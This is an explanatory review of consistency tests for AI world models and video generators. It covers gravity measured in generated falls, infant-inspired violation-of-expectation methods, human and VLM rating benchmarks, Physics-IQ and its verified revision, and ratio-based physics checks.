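# Checking AI world models through physical and causal consistency tests

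## World models and what a consistency test asks of them

A world model is a learned system that predicts how a scene or environment will change, often in response to an action. Developers use world models to generate video, to train robots and self-driving cars without risking the hardware, and to let a machine compare several actions before it takes one. The predictions can look convincing yet show impossible events, such as a cup that slides behind a box and is gone when the box moves. Consistency tests check for such errors. The tester picks a relation that any real event of that kind must satisfy, such as a conservation law, and checks whether the model's output satisfies it. Often this requires no recording of a real event, so the test can also be used on invented scenes.

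*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that living things carry working models of the world in their minds and try out actions there first. It also notes that researchers do not agree on what a world model is or what it should predict. Technical definitions do tend to share a core, which Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey of 200 papers, write as T: S × A → Π(S), a function that takes the present state and an action and returns a probability distribution over next states.

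### Three kinds of world model

Video generators produce video from text, an image or earlier frames. Many of them, including OpenAI's Sora, are diffusion models. To train one, engineers compress real clips and cut them into small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture over a short stretch of time. They then add random noise to the blocks and adjust the network until it recovers the clean ones. To make a new video, the network starts from pure noise and cleans it up, guided by a prompt. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes this method for Sora, and no step in it involves mass, force or time in seconds.

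V-JEPA, a family of models from Meta, makes predictions in an internal representation, the lists of numbers into which a network converts its input. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained the second version on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip. An encoder E turns the visible part x into a representation, and a predictor P fills in the representation of the hidden parts. Training shrinks the difference |P(E(x)) − Ē(y)| over the hidden parts, where y is the full clip and Ē is a slowly updated copy of E. Predicting representations lets the model ignore unpredictable detail, like the exact position of each leaf on a tree. The model produces no pictures to inspect, so tests of V-JEPA usually use the size of its prediction errors.

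An action-conditioned world model receives a sequence of actions, such as a robot's motor commands, and predicts their result. Assran and colleagues made one by freezing V-JEPA 2's encoder and training a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video. The predictor uses the earlier frames, the arm's state and the action to predict the representation of the next frame. A robot can then choose the candidate action whose predicted outcome is closest to a picture of the goal.

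A single network can now fill more than one of these roles. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of models that work as video generators, action-conditioned predictors or policies (systems that choose the actions), depending on the input. NVIDIA defines actions there as "causal variables that induce changes in the world state", but for cameras, hands and robot arms it computes the movement part of the action from the recorded change in position between moments. "Causal" therefore describes the role the designers intend. A tester has to find out whether the network treats an action as a cause or only as a clue to the next picture. Researchers dispute whether a video generator that takes no actions counts as a world model, but the same tests apply either way.

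### Why good prediction need not mean a learned law

Suppose someone gives a video generator a picture of a ball two metres above the floor and asks for the next two seconds. The ball drops smoothly, keeps its shape and lands where it should, but the fall takes about 1.5 seconds, while a real one would take 0.64 seconds.

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) measured falls like this one in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*. They rendered a starting image with a ball at a known height h, had a video generator continue it, measured the time t until impact, and computed the effective gravity as g = 2h/t². Wan 5B, an open video generator, averaged 1.81 m/s², compared with 9.81 m/s² on Earth.

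A model trained on a lot of real video can still get gravity wrong if training scores only single steps from real footage, because the penalty for each step is tiny. Suppose a model predicts one frame at a time, at 24 frames a second, and has the ball's position and speed right but gravity too weak by 8 m/s². In the next frame, it misplaces the ball by 7 millimetres, about 3% of the width of a basketball. If the model runs on its own predictions for a full second, the error grows to four metres.

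*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines one-step predictors and simulators separately. Under its definitions, a one-step predictor is not guaranteed to predict many steps in a row. A model counts as a simulator only if its rollouts (predicted futures) also stay usable over a long stretch, change in a sensible direction when the action changes, and obey the laws of the domain. Meeting one of these three conditions does not guarantee meeting the others.

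Diffusion generators usually produce a whole stretch of video at once, so the single-step arithmetic does not directly apply to them. Their problem is closer to what Wang and colleagues describe. They argue that current models sample from patterns in their training footage and do not solve equations of motion. If that footage contains a lot of slow motion, a slow fall is a good sample. Thozhiyoor and colleagues suggest slow-motion footage as one cause of their result, but they did not test this.

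### Four families of constraint

Under a conservation law, a total stays fixed while its parts change. When someone pours juice from a jug into a glass, the glass gains the juice that the jug loses. Momentum and energy are also conserved. As the falling ball loses height, its potential energy becomes kinetic energy, so after falling a distance d from rest its speed v satisfies v² = 2gd.

Geometric constraints relate a picture to the three-dimensional scene it shows. In a photograph of straight, level railway tracks, the rails and the edges of a parallel platform all converge toward the same vanishing point.

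Object permanence is the continued existence of an object while it is out of sight, like a cup behind a cereal box. *Object individuation in young infants* (Wilcox and Baillargeon, 1998) lists three things that researchers check about a hidden object: whether it continues to exist, whether it keeps its features and position (a cup should not come back as a mug), and whether it stays subject to the same physical regularities as a visible object.

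Causal structure is what depends on what. A lamp goes out when someone flips its switch and stays on when someone flips the switch for the hall. A single clip can show an effect coming before its cause, but most causal errors show up only when the tester compares two clips of the same scene in which someone flips a different switch.

The boundaries between these families are partly a matter of convention. *The Trinity of Consistency as a Defining Principle for General World Models* (2026) groups geometry with permanence as spatial consistency, and physical law with causality as temporal consistency. An error can also fall into two families, as when a ball vanishes in mid-air and violates both permanence and conservation of mass.

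### Looking real, obeying a law, being true, being useful

The slow ball fails the constraint even though it looks real. Its motion is smooth, its shadow may well follow it, and a viewer who isn't timing it could easily accept it.

If the predicted fall is corrected so that the ball accelerates at exactly 9.81 m/s², the clip satisfies the constraint but may still not match what happened. The person holding the real ball may have let go half a second later or tossed it sideways, and that fall would be just as lawful as the predicted one. A prediction can also match a recording in nearly every pixel and still violate the constraint, because the ball fills only a small part of the frame and may be falling at the wrong rate.

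Chu and colleagues measure the value of a world model by the quality of the decisions it supports. By that standard, the slow clip is good for a robot that has to choose whether to move a vase out from under the ball, because the ball lands in the right place, but worthless for a robot that has to catch the ball, because it would close its hand more than 0.8 seconds late. Appearance doesn't reliably show whether a model is useful. A clip can look right and still lead to a bad decision, and, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out, a model can also hold the information a decision needs and still render it badly.

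### What a violation shows and what a pass shows

Satisfying a constraint is necessary for being right, but not sufficient. Leaving air resistance aside, objects near the Earth's surface fall with an acceleration of about 9.81 m/s². If a ball in a clip falls with a different acceleration, the clip does not show a real fall on Earth, however good the rest of it is. But a ball with the right acceleration can still turn from red to blue on the way down, or sink through the floor. Passing a test shows that one kind of error is absent, to within the precision of the measurement. Passing many different tests is better evidence, but no list of tests covers every way of being wrong.

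Judging a model requires many clips, because a violation in one clip may not be typical of the model. In the individual falls that Wan 5B generated, acceleration ranged from 0.26 to 8.26 m/s².

A tester who infers an error from a violation makes two unstated assumptions, either of which can be false: that the measurement was correct and that the scene is what the tester took it to be.

Measurement is hard because most world models output only images. A conventional physics simulator can report the height of the ball at any moment, but Wang and colleagues checked 163 papers that built world models and found only six that let a user query the state or physical parameters of objects while the model runs. The tester therefore has to recover the height from the pixels with tracking software, which sometimes loses the ball. Thozhiyoor and colleagues removed tracking failures by hand, but they inspected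 only results above 50 m/s², so they would have missed a failure that made a ball seem slow. Frame rate also limits precision. A real half-metre drop lasts fewer than eight frames at 24 frames a second, and misjudging the impact by one frame shifts the computed gravity by roughly a quarter. On short drops, that could hide a small error or create the appearance of one, but it is far too small to explain a fivefold shortfall.

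False assumptions about the scene are the more interesting problem. A tester would also measure 1.81 m/s² from a real recording of a falling ball shot at 56 frames a second and played back at 24, or from a real fall of nearly eleven metres that they mistook for two. On the Moon, where gravity is about 1.6 m/s², that acceleration would be slightly too high. The time and length scales of a generated video aren't guaranteed, so the generator may have reproduced the law correctly even if the tester's measurement is off because they assumed the wrong scales.

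Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested whether a slow clock could explain the low estimates of g by estimating a single time correction for each model from one set of clips and applying it to another. Wan 5B's average rose to 10.24 m/s², close to the true value, but the corrected estimates for individual falls ranged from 1.76 to 49.15, which is hard to explain by a slow clock alone. They also put two balls at different heights in the same frame. Both balls share the video's clock and scale, so the ratio of the squared fall times should equal the ratio of the heights, t₁²/t₂² = h₁/h₂. This relational test relies on fewer assumptions than measuring g, but it still requires, among other things, a still camera and two balls that start from rest together.

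### From infants to video generators

Testing a mind or a machine with impossible events began in developmental psychology. Jean Piaget had concluded that infants lack object permanence until about nine months, because younger ones do not search for a hidden toy. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) used a test that required no reaching. In it, 21 infants watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the impossible event, it continued through the full 180 degrees, as though the box had gone. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already seen the full swing many times. Results with the box to one side, where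 neither motion was impossible, supported the interpretation that the infants were reacting to the impossibility. This approach, called the violation-of-expectation method, compares reactions to two closely matched events, one of which is impossible.

Infants do not develop all their expectations about object motion at the same time. *Early knowledge of object motion* (Spelke, Katz and colleagues, 1994) found that six-month-olds inferred that a hidden object travels along a connected, unobstructed path but did not show the same grasp of inertia, so passing a test of one constraint was a poor guide to whether they would pass a test of another.

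The drawbridge result has a serious rival explanation. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants*, pointed out that the 180-degree swing was both impossible and familiar, and that infants who have not finished taking something in may prefer to keep looking at it. They habituated different groups to different events, tested every infant on all of them, and found that familiarity and novelty alone accounted for the looking times. A later design removes much of this worry by making the final picture identical in both conditions. The infant sees an empty place behind an occluder, and the conditions differ only in whether an object was there before the occluder closed. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* uses this design with pupil size as the measure, and its title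 states the result.

*IntPhys* (2018) applied the method to machines, using matched possible and impossible clips and a plausibility score in place of looking time. Its successor, *IntPhys 2* (2025), added moving cameras and more varied scenes. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to V-JEPA. It measures "surprise" as the distance between the representation the model predicts and the one it computes from the frames that follow. If a ball rolls behind an occluder and never comes out, a model that has learned object permanence should have a larger error than when the ball reappears.

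The method inherited an old objection, that the extra error on an impossible clip may come from something other than the violation. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation becomes visible and checked whether the extra error occurred there. For an early checkpoint of a V-JEPA model trained on head-camera footage from young children, the usual whole-video score correctly identified the impossible clip in 66 of 150 pairs. In 19 of those 66, the error at the site of the violation was higher for the possible clip, so the correct result came from error elsewhere in the video.

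In February 2024 OpenAI wrote that scaling up video generators is "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". It cited scenes that moved consistently in three dimensions as the camera turned, and people and objects that persisted while hidden, "often, though not always". It also listed failures, including glass that did not shatter properly and objects that appeared from nowhere. OpenAI's researchers judged both the successes and the failures by eye from sample videos.

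## Ratings by people and AI judges, and comparison with real footage

Researchers have since turned this kind of visual inspection into a formal test. They write a fixed set of prompts, have several generators make a video for each, and ask people or a vision-language model (VLM) to rate how plausible the videos are. A VLM takes images or video along with text and answers in text. In the other common design, the tester gives the generator the opening of a real or simulated event and measures how closely its continuation matches what happened next.

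### Ratings by people

Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) ran one of the largest rating studies so far in *PhyGround*. They gave eight video generators the same 250 prompts, each with an opening image to continue, and collected 2,000 videos. The benchmark covers 13 physical laws from solid mechanics, fluid dynamics and optics. Raters scored each video only on the two to four laws that applied to it, from 1 (fully implausible) to 5 (fully plausible). They also scored how well it matched the prompt, whether events came in a sensible order and whether objects persisted. Lin and colleagues kept the laws separate because a single score can hide an error. In a video of someone pouring juice, the liquid may flow convincingly while the total amount shrinks, so the video deserves a high score for flow and a low one for continuity.

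Lin and colleagues recruited 459 raters. Each did a short training exercise and then watched about 13 videos in random order, without knowing which model had made them. By the team's count, the 12 annotators of VideoPhy-2, a 2025 benchmark centred on actions, had to label about 1,700 videos each, and tired raters take shortcuts. Lin and colleagues then dropped any of their own raters whose answers suggested they had not been paying attention, such as those who gave everything the same score, which left 352.

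Google's Veo 3.1 and the 27-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2, an open model, tied for the highest average, 3.28. Veo scored much higher on fluids (3.65 against 3.18), while Wan scored slightly higher on solid bodies (3.23 against 3.12). Across all eight generators, solid bodies had the lowest average, 2.79, and optics the highest, 3.24.

The ranking is stable: when Lin and colleagues split the raters into random halves, the two halves ranked the generators almost identically (rank correlation 0.93). Individual ratings are much noisier. When two raters had each scored videos from the same pair of generators on the same prompt, they agreed about which was better 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

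Agreement doesn't show that the raters are right, though, because averaging their ratings doesn't remove the errors they share. For gravity, raters saw the note "unsupported objects fall downward, projectiles follow curved trajectories, poured liquids descend". A ball that falls with less than a fifth of Earth's gravity, like the average one from Wan 5B, fits that description.

An earlier benchmark shows the same weakness more plainly. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *WorldModelBench*, asked 65 people to judge videos from 14 generators, using 350 prompts from fields such as driving and robotics. The voters gave a 0 or a 1 for each of five laws:

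- objects do not start moving without a force (Newton's first law)
- solid objects keep their mass and do not deform oddly
- liquids flow naturally
- objects do not pass through each other
- objects obey gravity, so they do not float, for example

All 14 generators scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on gravity, even though some were poor by the standards of the time. On mass and deformation, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.88. A viewer notices a melting chair at once, but a yes-or-no question about gravity mostly detects objects that hang in the air.

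*PhyWorldBench* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten text-to-video generators on 1,050 prompts, some of which ask for events that break the laws of physics. To do well on one of these "anti-physics" prompts, a generator has to follow the instruction and keep the rest of the scene coherent. If the prompt asks for an apple that falls upward, the apple should rise and remain the same apple throughout. A generator that shows an ordinary fall instead is probably repeating what apples do in its training footage. Raters judging responses to these prompts can't mark down everything that looks impossible.

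### Whether a VLM can replace the raters

Hiring hundreds of raters is expensive, so benchmark builders often also supply an automatic judge. Lin and colleagues trained one, PhyJudge-9B, on their raters' scores for seven of the eight generators and tested it on videos from the eighth, Veo 3.1. The judge receives frames from the video, the prompt, and two or three specific things to check for the physical law being tested. Its bias was 3.3%, compared with 13.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 16.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

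That figure shows that PhyJudge-9B is neither too generous nor too harsh overall with one generator's videos, but it doesn't show that the judge can pick out the bad ones. For each law, Lin and colleagues take the judge's average score J and the raters' average score H, and compute the bias as |J − H| / H, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If the raters gave two videos a 1 and a 5, and the judge gave them a 5 and a 1, the bias would be zero.

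The scores that general-purpose judges give also depend on how they are prompted. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave videos of fluids an average of 1.86 without a checklist and 3.29 with one, while people gave them 3.57. Asking Claude to write out its reasoning first more than doubled its bias, to 29.8%. In one test, Veo 3.1 generated a video of a teapot turning in front of a mirror. People rated the reflection 4.7 out of 5, but Gemini rated it 1 on the grounds that it broke the laws of optics.

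Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Question Scene Graph*, tried to find out which part of judging a video VLMs get wrong. In their method, PQSG, a VLM turns the prompt into a set of linked yes-or-no questions. Questions about objects come first ("Are there two pillows?"), then questions about actions, then questions about physics, such as whether the pillows give way when a ball lands on them. A VLM then answers them one at a time from the video. If the answer to a question is no, every question that depends on it is also marked no, so the judge doesn't have to assess how a ball falls when the video has no ball.

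The VLMs were much better at writing the questions than at answering them. Their questions covered more than 90% of what human-written ones did, and few were irrelevant. On 444 questions about 30 videos, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 agreed with human answers 88.4% of the time for objects, but only 63.4% for actions and 64.6% for physics. It tended to answer yes. In one video, smoke shot out sideways like a flare, but the model described it as rising with a slight drift, as smoke normally does.

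PQSG scores based on GPT-5.5's answers correlated at 0.48 with people's overall ratings of the videos, compared with 0.35 for VideoPhy-2's automatic judge. When people answered the PQSG questions, the correlation rose to 0.80, so the questions are good enough and most of the loss comes from GPT-5.5 misjudging what the videos show.

Human answers can be wrong too, and a cleaner test uses videos whose correctness the tester already knows. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, filmed pairs of objects whose motions must stand in a fixed relation, and added simulations, some of which deliberately break the relation. For example, two blocks of different mass but the same material should slide down identical slopes in the same time. A VLM watched each video and answered pass or fail. Gemini 3 Flash was right in 66% of cases and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro in 55%. Two of Alibaba's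 Qwen models scored 50% and 54%, where guessing would get about half. (The video generators in the same study were no better at producing these relations, and none averaged above 0.42 out of 1.)

Gemini 3 Flash's scores varied by type of event. It scored 90% on springs, where the heavier of two weights should stretch its spring proportionally further, and 84% on the sliding blocks. It scored 47% on a solid and a hollow cylinder rolling down a slope, where the hollow one should arrive later by a particular ratio. The stretch of a spring at rest is visible in a single frame, and it isn't hard to see whether two blocks arrive together. Checking the ratio of two times requires measuring them, and there is little sign that the model did so.

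GPT-5.5 may have received too few frames to judge timing accurately. Pothiraj and colleagues gave it eight frames a second, and Lin and colleagues used four for their main results. Even at eight frames a second, placing the landing of a half-metre drop one frame late would roughly halve the apparent gravity. Lin and colleagues also tried one, two and eight frames a second, with little effect on the scores, as one would expect if the judges relied mostly on how things look and little on how long they take.

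An unreliable judge does more damage when developers use its scores to train a video generator. Li and colleagues built a small judge that beat GPT-4o by 8.6% at predicting human labels, then trained a generator to raise its score from that judge. They report better videos, but this training rewards an error the judge misses as much as it rewards correct physics.

Developers have already replaced several of the judges in these studies, and newer ones may well do better. Evaluations can also rely less on such judges. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM only to check that a video is steady and clear enough to measure. Tracking software then takes the measurements that determine the physics score. This combination agreed with human rankings better than a VLM that judged the physics directly. Given the PQSG results, this seems like the right way to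 divide the work, since the VLM only has to answer questions about objects, which it mostly gets right.

### Scoring against a recording

A tester who has a recording of the real event can compare the generated video with it directly, without a judge. Motamed, Culp and colleagues used this method in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* because they found VLMs too insensitive to violations of physics. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, is now a standard one that developers cite when they release a model.

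Physics-IQ tests video generators against footage of 66 short experiments in solid mechanics, fluids, optics, heat and magnetism. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes and interrupts the chain. Three fixed cameras recorded each experiment twice, producing 396 eight-second videos. The generator receives a caption that describes the scene without revealing the outcome, along with the first three seconds of video or, if it can't take video as input, the frame at the three-second mark. It then generates the next five seconds.

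To compare the two videos, software marks every pixel that changes noticeably from one frame to the next, first in the recording and then in the generated video. If A and B are the marked areas, their intersection over union is

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the area where both videos show movement divided by the area where at least one does. Physics-IQ uses this measure in three forms. Spatial IoU covers only where something moved at any point in the five seconds. Spatiotemporal IoU compares the videos frame by frame, so a domino that falls in the right place a second late loses points. Weighted spatial IoU takes into account how often each spot moved, which separates a swinging pendulum from a ball that rolls through once. A fourth measure, the average squared difference between pixel values, picks up errors like a ball that changes colour.

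Real events don't repeat exactly, even when the experimenter does everything the same way. Two takes of the same experiment had an average spatial IoU of 0.68 and a spatiotemporal IoU of 0.54. Motamed and colleagues treat this level of agreement as the ceiling. They divide the generator's overlap with the first take by the second take's overlap with the first, and subtract a penalty for extra pixel error. A generator scores 100 if it matches the first take as well as the second take does.

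In the original results, which are now out of date, Google's VideoPoet scored highest of eight models with 29.5, and OpenAI's first Sora scored lowest with 10.0. Sora's videos were also the hardest for Gemini 1.5 Pro to tell from real ones. When shown a real video and a Sora video side by side, it identified the fake only 55.6% of the time. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics scores, though with only eight models they could have missed a fairly strong one.

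Sora scored low partly because it often cut to a new camera angle, which changes nearly every pixel whether or not the physics is correct. Motamed and colleagues expected the score to improve substantially if a later version kept the camera still.

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the benchmark for such problems, advised by two of its creators. Of the 198 reference videos, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement that wasn't part of the experiment. One prompt described a paintbrush on a rotating platform, but the brush itself was rotating. In several experiments with falling objects, the mechanical grabbers that released them also moved, so a generator lost points if it failed to predict that movement. The team rewrote the prompts and froze the stray movement in the recordings.

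They also changed the arithmetic. The original score adds up the overlaps across all the videos before dividing, so an experiment whose two takes match closely counts for more than one whose takes differ a lot. The new one scores each video n separately:

sₙ = ¼ [ min(1, r_MSE / v_MSE) + Σ min(1, v_M / r_M) ]

Here v compares the generated video with the first take, r compares the second take with the first, MSE is the pixel error, and the sum runs over the three kinds of overlap M. Each part is capped at 1, so a very good result on one measure can't make up for a bad one on another.

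Rädsch and colleagues ran six current generators through both versions, four times each, with these average scores out of 100:

| Generator | Original prompts, recordings and formula | Verified version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

The two columns use different formulas, so the order matters more than the change in any one number. Wan 2.2 drops from first place to third. Its score fell more than any other model's when the stray movement was removed, which suggests that some of its lead came from matching things unrelated to the experiments. Sora 2 gained most from the new prompts, largely because they stopped much of its unwanted camera movement. With the original recordings and formula, the new prompts alone raised its score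 from 12.7 to 25.3.

Sora 2 is also a warning about hosted models. In October 2025, soon after its release, a single run with the original prompts and scoring gave 42.8. By December the score was 13.5, and in April 2026 it was 12.7. Rädsch and colleagues checked that the fall was real but don't explain it. A developer can alter a hosted model without changing its name, so a score for one is only good for the date of the test. (The same goes for hosted VLM judges.)

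When Rädsch and colleagues wrote, the highest score on the original benchmark was 62.6, from a method that uses a separate world model to steer a video generator while it runs. This is more than twice VideoPoet's score but well below the score of a second take of the same experiment.

Reference videos are easier to produce with a simulator than with a camera, and a simulator also gives the exact outline of every object. *WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 425 simulated videos and 44 real ones, each about a single idea such as object permanence or support. Software tracks the objects through the generated video, and the score is the intersection over union (IoU) between their outlines and the true ones. The 7-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's first Cosmos model averaged 0.45 over 33 frames and 0.26 over 121, so scores from clips of different lengths aren't comparable.

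In a study with 50 people, WorldBench scores correlated well with human ratings, from 0.66 for consistency to 0.85 for motion quality. This correlation is reassuring about large errors but is weaker evidence about small ones, for the same reason that agreement between raters is.

Comparing outlines works poorly for small objects. A ball that trails the true one by its own diameter has zero overlap with it, the same score as a ball that has vanished, even though the first is a minor timing error and the second is a failure of object permanence. *RigidBench* (2026), which uses photorealistic simulations of everyday objects in events such as falls and collisions, addresses this by reporting ten measurements separately, including measures of motion, shape and identity. An earlier version of *RigidBench*, with a different set of tasks and seven generators, found almost no correlation between how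 accurately a video followed the true path and how good it looked (r = 0.002).

### One first frame, several valid futures

The main objection to these comparisons is that a still picture rarely determines what happens next. Suppose the first frame shows a tennis ball near the edge of a table 80 centimetres high. The frame doesn't show the ball's speed. If the ball rolls off at 0.5 metres per second, it lands 20 centimetres from the table, and at 1.5 metres per second it lands 61 centimetres away. Both falls are physically possible. But if the ball in the real recording was moving at 1 metre per second, it landed 40 centimetres away, and neither of the other two balls overlaps with it when it hits the floor.

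Rädsch and colleagues say that Physics-IQ can mark down a plausible video for showing a different but valid outcome, and Thozhiyoor and colleagues make the same criticism of trajectory matching in general. *RigidBench* states that its trajectory measurements report closeness to one simulated continuation, which is narrower than physical plausibility. People and VLMs can accept any valid outcome when they rate videos, but they miss errors in timing and amount. Comparison with a reference exposes those errors but can't distinguish them from harmless differences in speed.

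One remedy is to write prompts that make the outcome predictable. Rädsch and colleagues want a person who reads the prompt and looks at the first frame to be able to predict the outcome with confidence, but without the answer being obvious. It is hard to meet both requirements. One of the original prompts described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck but didn't give its speed, and in HunyuanVideo-1.5's video the ball stopped. The new prompt says that the ball hits the duck, which removes the ambiguity by giving away part of the answer.

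Lin and colleagues deliberately state the outcome in the prompt to help their raters. They change "A ball rolls across a table" so that the ball also reaches the edge and falls off. Every generator then has to attempt the same event, and the raters know what to look for. But the test no longer shows whether a generator would have predicted the fall, only whether it can depict one correctly when asked.

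The other remedy is to score a video against several references and keep the best match. Physics-IQ already has two takes of everything, but it uses the second only to set the score ceiling. Adding more takes would be of limited help, because each one repeats the same setup as exactly as possible and differs from the others by accidents of friction and release. The first frame also allows futures that differ in things like the speed of the ball. To cover those, the tester has to vary the hidden quantities deliberately, which is easy in a simulator but laborious when filming.

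The number of references needed also grows quickly. In the tennis ball example, the physically possible landing points between the slowest and the fastest roll span about 40 centimetres, so six references would cover them at intervals of one ball's width. If the ball's direction and bounce also need six values each, the total rises to 216. No practical number of references would cover the ways a glass can shatter.

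When only the best match counts, adding references can only raise the score, for bad videos as well as good ones. The ceiling has to rise too, so a tester can reset it by holding back one real or simulated outcome and scoring it against the others. The best match also doesn't measure whether a generator shows each outcome as often as it should. A generator that always shows the slowest roll would score perfectly, even though a world model in the technical sense should return a distribution over what might happen next. To test that distribution, a tester has to generate many videos from the same frame and compare the whole set with the set of references.

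Some questions can be answered without ratings or real footage. The tennis ball takes 0.40 seconds to reach the floor, however fast it is moving when it rolls off the table. A tester who knows the table's height and the frame rate can check the fall time directly.

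## Measuring physical laws in generated video

The tester usually doesn't know a generated video's scale or clock rate, but some tests don't need them. Both cancel in the ratio of two balls' fall times, for example, and in ratios derived from many other physical laws.

### Ratios without metres or seconds

The steps are the same for every law. Tracking software outlines the objects and follows them from frame to frame, giving positions in pixels and times in frames. The tester then finds the key events, such as the release, the highest point and the landing. From these, the tester computes the ratio and compares it with the value the law requires.

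Take a ball that someone throws at 45 degrees with speed v and that lands at the height it started from. Its horizontal and vertical speeds at launch are both v/√2. Gravity g stops the upward motion at a height

H = (v/√2)² / 2g = v²/4g.

The ball takes v/(√2 g) to go up and as long to come down, so in that time it travels a horizontal distance

R = (v/√2) × 2v/(√2 g) = v²/g.

Dividing H by R gives 1/4. The launch speed and gravity cancel, and so does the size of a pixel, because H and R are lengths in the same picture.

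Pendulums work in a similar way. A bob on a string of length L, at a small angle θ from the vertical, accelerates back along its arc at g sin θ, which is almost exactly gθ. The angle therefore obeys θ″ = −(g/L)θ, and the bob swings with period T = 2π√(L/g). Two pendulums in the same scene share g, so

T₁/T₂ = √(L₁/L₂).

If one pendulum's string is twice as long as another's, it takes 1.41 times as long to swing back and forth. The tester can measure the swing time in frames and the string length in pixels, provided both pendulums hang at the same distance from the camera.

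Even a single object can provide a ratio. A ball that starts from rest falls ½gt² in time t, so the total distances it has fallen after one, two and three equal intervals are in the ratio 1:4:9, and the distances it covers in each interval are in the ratio 1:3:5. A ball that rolls without slipping moves forward at v = ωr, where ω is its rate of spin and r is its radius, so a mark on its surface is enough to check whether it is skidding.

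A ratio cannot test a quantity that cancels out of it. A ball thrown at 45 degrees gives H/R = 1/4 on the Moon as well as on Earth, so this ratio cannot show that a video has a fifth of Earth's gravity. The ratio does depend on the launch angle θ. Its general value is (tan θ)/4, so a ball that leaves at 50 degrees gives 0.30 even though its path obeys the laws of physics. The camera also has to view the throw from the side, because a ball that moves partly towards the camera covers less of the picture. In a ratio of fall times, a clock error cancels only if it is constant. If a clip starts in slow motion and speeds up once the first of two balls has landed, the ratio of their fall times will be wrong.

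### Balls that fall too slowly

Thozhiyoor and colleagues measured slow falls in other generators besides Wan 5B. They rendered 75 drops from heights between half a metre and four metres. Average gravity in the generated falls ranged from 0.38 to 2.27 m/s², depending on the generator, so even the highest average was much closer to the Moon's gravity than to the Earth's. Stating the drop height, ball diameter and camera position in the prompt brought no significant improvement, and correcting the clock separately for each scene didn't help much either.

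The two-ball test used 50 rendered scenes in which two balls drop from different heights. Until the lower ball lands, both should have fallen the same distance. In clips from Wan 14B and Google's Veo 3, the higher ball lagged far behind. No choice of scale or constant playback speed can explain this lag.

Larger models did no better. The 14-billion-parameter versions of Wan and Cosmos tended to produce slower falls than the smaller versions. A few very fast falls made Wan 14B's average comparatively high, but most of its falls were much too slow.

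Thozhiyoor and colleagues made gravity in Wan 5B's videos more realistic by adding a small set of trainable weights and training them on 100 rendered clips of single falling balls. Average gravity rose from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s². The improvement carried over to two-ball drops and to objects on inclined planes, neither of which appeared in the training clips. Gravity in individual falls still ranged from 1.24 to 16.64 m/s², so the model had learned to make balls fall faster but not that gravity is the same for all of them.

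### Eight kinds of motion

In *Principia*, Thozhiyoor and colleagues extended the two-ball idea to eight kinds of motion. They recorded more than 750 videos of paired objects and threw out those with flaws such as staggered release or sideways drift. That left 401 scenes, which they expanded to 529 by editing backgrounds and lighting. The generator receives the first frame, with the experimenter and release mechanism edited out, and a prompt describing the setup.

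For each kind of motion, the law says that two quantities F₁ and F₂ should be equal. In the pendulum test, for example, F₁ is T₁/T₂ and F₂ is √(L₁/L₂). The score is

S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|),

which is 1 when they match and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Projectiles and momentum are exceptions. There the score is only the share of scenes in which the right object travels farther.

| Motion | What should hold | Best generator | Real recordings |
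|---|---|---|---|
| Free fall from two heights | h₁/h₂ = (t₁/t₂)² | 0.54 (Wan 2.2 14B) | 0.93 |
| Bounce | rebound height is the same fraction of drop height | 0.50 (Wan 2.2 14B) | 0.98 |
| Blocks of different mass on a slope | equal arrival times | 0.85 (Omni) | 0.96 |
| Solid and hollow cylinder on a slope | hollow one later by a fixed ratio | 0.78 (Omni) | 0.94 |
| Pendulums | T₁/T₂ = √(L₁/L₂) | 0.55 (Omni) | 0.90 |
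| Weights on springs | stretch in proportion to mass | 0.38 (Veo 3.1) | 0.88 |
| Projectiles | higher launch lands farther (order only) | 0.25 (Veo 3.1) | 1.00 |
| Ball strikes block | higher release or lighter block, longer slide (order only) | 0.07 (Cosmos 2.5 2B) | 1.00 |

Overall, the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 came first with 0.42, just ahead of Google's Omni with 0.41 and Veo 3.1 with 0.38. The smaller Wan and the two versions of NVIDIA's Cosmos 2.5 scored between 0.15 and 0.21. All six score about 0.8 on VBench, a widely used benchmark of visual quality, so VBench does not capture these differences.

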